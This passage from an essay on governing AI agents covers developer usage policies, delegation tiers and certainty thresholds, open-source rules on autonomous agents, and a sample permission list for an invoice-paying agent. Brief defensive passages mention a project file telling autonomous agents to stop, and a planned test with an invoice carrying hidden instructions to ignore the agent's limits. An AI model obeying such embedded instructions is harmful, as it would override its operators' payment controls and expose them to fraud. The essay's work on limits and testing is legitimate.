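Anthropic also exempts a decision from human review when the model only applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the person. A platform could use this exemption to have the model suspend a driver whose licence has expired, though the EU's platform directive would still require a human to make even this harmless decision.

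Another exemption covers some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered or granting a public benefit. A reduced payment doesn't qualify. The favourable decisions don't include loans or job offers. Leaving out job offers makes sense, because hiring one applicant usually means rejecting the others.

Anthropic bans customers from using its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, even if a human reviews them.

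### From "decisions" to "actions"

The entry in OpenAI's current *Usage policies* is almost the same as in a copy printed in November 2025, but it refers to high-stakes "actions" instead of "decisions". The new term includes "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other important interests.

The change matters for agents because, under the old wording, a customer whose agent moved someone's savings or filed an immigration form could argue that the agent had only carried out a task, not made a decision. OpenAI had already restricted some actions for one product. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to let the agent make decisions in sensitive areas without a human, and separately told them not to automate actions such as stock trading.

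The broader wording has a cost, because the customer now has to work out which of an agent's many steps "materially affect" somebody.

Anthropic has also changed which uses its list covers. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to cases where consumers see the model's output, leaving out dealings between businesses. A bank could have argued that the requirements didn't cover a tool used only by its loan officers. The current policy drops that limit and applies to anyone who uses the model for a recommendation in one of the eleven areas.

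The same revision loosened other rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that it took journalism off Anthropic's high-risk list and that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The AI Act lets the European Commission remove a high-risk use from the Act's list only if two conditions hold, but Anthropic's policy sets no conditions for removing an area.

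### Why companies can move quickly

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new version on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its revision. By comparison, a restriction under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, takes years to adopt.

Developers save most of this time because they don't have to consult anyone. Anthropic bases its yearly update on what its models can now do and on feedback from customers. A bank that uses the model is a customer, but the people it refuses loans to generally are not. By contrast, anyone may comment on a proposed chemical restriction, including people who never buy the product.

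A developer has better evidence than most regulators about some kinds of misuse because it can observe them on its own systems. Anthropic, for example, found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and then gathered its scattered rules on such campaigns into one section. It would learn much less about wrongful dismissals, because the employer holds the evidence of which dismissed workers were innocent.

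OpenAI also gave up a permit system, according to its changelog. In 2021 and 2022, developers had to submit their applications for review. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making them wait for its approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register, relying on monitoring instead. The 2026 revision sets out approval requirements for customers in national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

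### Exceptions and enforcement

All three developers can make exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case, considering who the partner is, what it wants to do and which safeguards it will use. Google may make an exception where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

AI developers' policies allow exceptions for customers on looser terms than chemical law sets for exemptions. None of the policies requires the customer to show that it has no alternative, sets an end date for the exception, or commits the developer to publishing the exceptions it grants. A rival company or a campaign group would therefore find it hard to object to an exception.

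The effect of a company's weapons ban can depend heavily on its exceptions. Governments could not agree in Geneva to start negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's standard policy already forbids customers to use its models for targeting or fire control. OpenAI also bans weapons use, though it may approve national security work if the customer preserves human judgement over the use of force. These rules took far less time than a treaty would. However, they bind only customers, and a developer may negotiate them with the governments whose weapons cause the most concern, which can look for another supplier if they dislike the terms.

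Enforcement is the other weak point. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn them, slow their access or cut it off. Real-time safeguards also block some outputs. A small authorisation scheme lets customers doing legitimate work in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

Blocking works best when the request reveals the danger, as a request for malicious code often does. But a developer that sees only a letter dismissing a courier cannot tell whether a manager opened her file first. The courier is also not a party to the contract between the developer and its customer. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has wrongly enforced a policy against them, but the policy includes no similar appeal for people harmed by a customer's agent.

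### Deciding whether to use an agent at all

The company that deploys an agent knows its own work better than the developer does, so it can write a more precise list. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that it begin by writing down why it needs an agent. Their *Agency Justification Record* has six criteria, and a good candidate should meet most of them:

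- nobody can reliably fix the steps in advance
- the work involves messy material, such as letters or clinical notes
- the system has to act in other systems as well as write text
- someone can see whether it is making progress
- the team can limit the harm
- the agent should beat a simpler tool by a margin that the team sets beforehand

In one example of the record's use, an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital meets all six criteria. The team would have to show that it reduces delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In a second example, a proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the criteria, mainly because the steps are predictable and a single call to a language model would be enough.

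This resembles the search for alternatives in chemical law, and the burden is on the people who want the agent. Setting the margin in advance also stops the team from picking a measure after the trial because it makes the results look good.

Certain facts also rule out an agent regardless of the other answers, including that its actions would be "irreversible or high-stakes". Taken literally, this would rule out the hospital agent, since a mistake in a patient's medication can kill. The rule makes sense only if it applies to what the agent may do by itself, which their second document covers.

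The *Agentic Delegation Policy* sorts actions into three tiers. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or modify standing medication orders, even if someone tells it to.

The policy also covers when the agent must stop. For example, the agent hands a case back to staff if information is still missing from the chart after two hours. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is itself a decision about what it may do, and that teams often forget to make this decision. After a model upgrade, the team must retest whether the agent stays within its tiers.

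Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not tried the documents on a real system. They make a good case, though, that documents like these are missing. In an index they cite of 30 deployed agents, 25 had no published internal safety evaluations and 23 had no outside testing. A customer who buys such an agent has little evidence that its built-in list works.

### More certainty for more serious actions

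Three tiers are easy to understand but rather coarse. A payment of €5 and one of €50,000 are the same kind of action, but few companies would treat them alike. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take without asking.

An action falls inside the envelope if it meets four conditions. The agent has understood the request, relies on permitted evidence, follows an approved method and has the authority to act. Often nobody can be sure of all four, so the company sets the probability it requires, which rises with the severity of the action. In symbols, the agent may take action *a* if

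Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises.

One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the new flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old. If the flight is international or exceeds the fare cap, the agent has to ask. Within these limits, it may put a fare on hold, which it can release later, but it may not buy the ticket.

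Suppose the company requires 90% certainty to hold a fare and 99% to buy one, and the agent is 98% sure of each of the four conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them are met is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so the agent may hold the fare but not buy it. To buy, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

If the agent estimates these probabilities itself, overconfidence gives it more authority. To check for this, somebody would have to review several hundred actions that the agent rated 99% certain to be authorised and confirm that only about one in a hundred was unauthorised. Armesto and Kolb offer a framework and suggest ways to test it, but they do not report a trial.

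A sequence of actions may be unacceptable even if each step is acceptable alone. For example, many companies let an employee draft some payments and approve others, but forbid the same person to do both for one payment. The limits set for an agent therefore need to include rules about combinations and running totals as well as single actions. These rules would catch some of the harm that an agent can do in many small steps, without limiting how many steps it takes.

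A decision that a company reserves for people on principle, such as dismissal, belongs in a prohibited tier however certain the agent is.

### Open-source projects and unsupervised agents

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been writing their own lists. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer reads and accepts or rejects. An agent can now write a change in minutes that takes a volunteer an hour to check.

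Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for rules on AI in the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and in 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies they found, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a lot of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change, and only three accept full automation.

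The study found 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents, fewer than the best-known examples suggest. That is about 9% of the policies if no project is counted twice. The code editor Zed, for example, does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. Many other projects would reject an unsupervised agent's work in practice, because they require a human to understand it.

Some projects address agents directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, software for running language models, use a file to tell any fully autonomous agent that reads it to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This is easy to try, but it works only if the agent reads and obeys the file.

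Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to come from an agent, and close it after three days unless a real person responds, so they don't have to prove who wrote it. Another project, Kilo Code, allows each contributor at most three open pull requests at a time, which limits the volume of work whether it comes from people or agents.

The reasons are mostly practical, since maintainers have too little time to read everything. But at least one project barred AI from tasks labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, presumably to keep them for beginners who want to learn, a reason that would still apply if the software improved.

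These lists change quickly. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files that contain only an AI policy. Contributors created 84 of them in 2026, and just over half had already changed at least once. Most revisions with a clear explanation made the rules stricter or clearer, but one project replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

### The case for acting through an agent

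Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think that people should be free to use agents online, and that anyone who restricts this use should have to justify it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a person who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. They reason that the agent needs no right of its own because it only exercises hers. It is more like a browser than a second customer, and her choice of browser should not matter to a website.

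One objection is that a service may forbid a customer from lending her account to a friend, so it should also be able to forbid her from letting an agent use it. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas the agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a paying customer.

They accept a restriction if it actually serves its aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and it does no more harm than good. It must also respond to a concrete risk, shown by past incidents or safety tests. Valid reasons can include preventing fraud, limiting the load on servers, protecting other people's privacy and keeping certain spaces, such as support groups, for humans, but not protecting a company from competition. In return, agents have to identify themselves.

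AI agents can be expensive for websites. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. Agents also don't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already block advertisements and that agents could make small payments for what they read, but they admit they have no complete plan for how websites would earn money.

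American courts may be heading the other way. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues see a rule emerging from the case that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, take a middle position, using an economic model of a user, an agent's developer and a platform. If the platform can block any agent, users and developers will invest too little in agents, because the platform could shut them out after they have spent the money. If users can send in any agent they like, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu would protect only certified agents from being blocked. The user must be able to withdraw the agent's authority, and outsiders must be able to audit what it did. Their simulations illustrate the argument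 but do not estimate the size of these effects in any real market.

This argument is strong when people use agents for their own affairs, such as comparing insurance or cancelling a subscription. It is much weaker for barred decisions. A manager is entitled to dismiss a courier, but when he hands that decision to an agent, most of the risk falls on the courier, who did not delegate anything.

The proportionality test is still useful for people who write lists. Maintainers who ban autonomous agents from an open-source project because of the workload should ask whether a cap of three pull requests would be enough. But a volunteer project has far less power over people than Amazon does, so it seems reasonable to require less justification from it.

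### A list for a finance agent

Suppose a wholesaler receives 4,000 invoices a month and wants an agent to handle them. It should first consider whether it needs one, because comparing an invoice with an order and a delivery note is a fixed routine that ordinary software can do. An agent may be worth having for the rest of the work, such as reading badly scanned invoices and writing to suppliers about missing deliveries. The wholesaler decides that the agent must cut late payments by a fifth within three months, and then writes this list.

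| Action | What the agent may do | Owner | Exemption | Evidence needed to loosen the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice that matches an order | Pay up to €500 alone, with a limit of €1,000 per supplier per month; a clerk approves anything more, and the finance director anything over €10,000 | Head of payments | Electricity bills up to €2,000, for six months | No errors in a random sample of 1,500 payments |
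| Rejecting an invoice | Ask the supplier about it; a clerk decides | Head of payments | None | An independent check finds that the agent's proposed rejections are more accurate than the clerks' |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Nothing; a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | Head of security | None | A reliable way to confirm who owns the new account |
| Cutting the credit limit of a customer who is a sole trader | Recommend; a qualified person decides | Credit manager | None | A change in the developer's policy and any relevant law, followed by a test |

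The €500 limit comes from a rough calculation. A clerk who costs €40 an hour takes three minutes to check an invoice, so each check costs €2. Suppose one matched invoice in 500 is wrong, the company never recovers the money if it pays, and a clerk would catch 80% of these mistakes. A check then saves an average of 0.16% of the invoice, which is €0.80 on a €500 invoice and €2 on a €1,250 invoice.

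On these figures the limit could be €1,250. The company starts lower because it has only guessed the error rate, and because a fraudster who learns the limit will send invoices just below it. The monthly limit per supplier also guards against fraud. If a fraudster splits a false bill for €4,000 into eight of €500, the agent pays two and the other six go to a clerk. If 3,000 of the 4,000 invoices fall within both limits, the agent saves 150 hours of checking a month.

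Rejecting a payment has its own entry on the list because a wrongful rejection may leave a freelancer unable to pay her rent, while a wrongful payment costs the company money.

Each entry on the list has a named owner who answers for it and can tighten it the same day. Loosening an entry should be harder. The head of payments' budget benefits when the agent does more, so an internal auditor draws the sample and checks it. The head of payments must also justify the exemption for electricity bills by showing that clerks did not need to correct any in the previous year. The exemption lapses after six months unless someone makes the case for it again.

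The sample has to be large because errors are rare. If one payment in 500 were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 1,500 would be about 5%, so a clean sample is fairly good evidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that. Checking the sample takes 75 hours, half the time the agent saves in a month. After a major model upgrade, the company would need new evidence and a few deliberate tests, such as an invoice for €501 and an invoice with hidden instructions to ignore the agent's limits.

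The first review is due on 1 March 2027. If nobody carries it out, the agent can't make payments on its own until somebody does. The clerks can take over the payments, though they will need the extra 150 hours a month.
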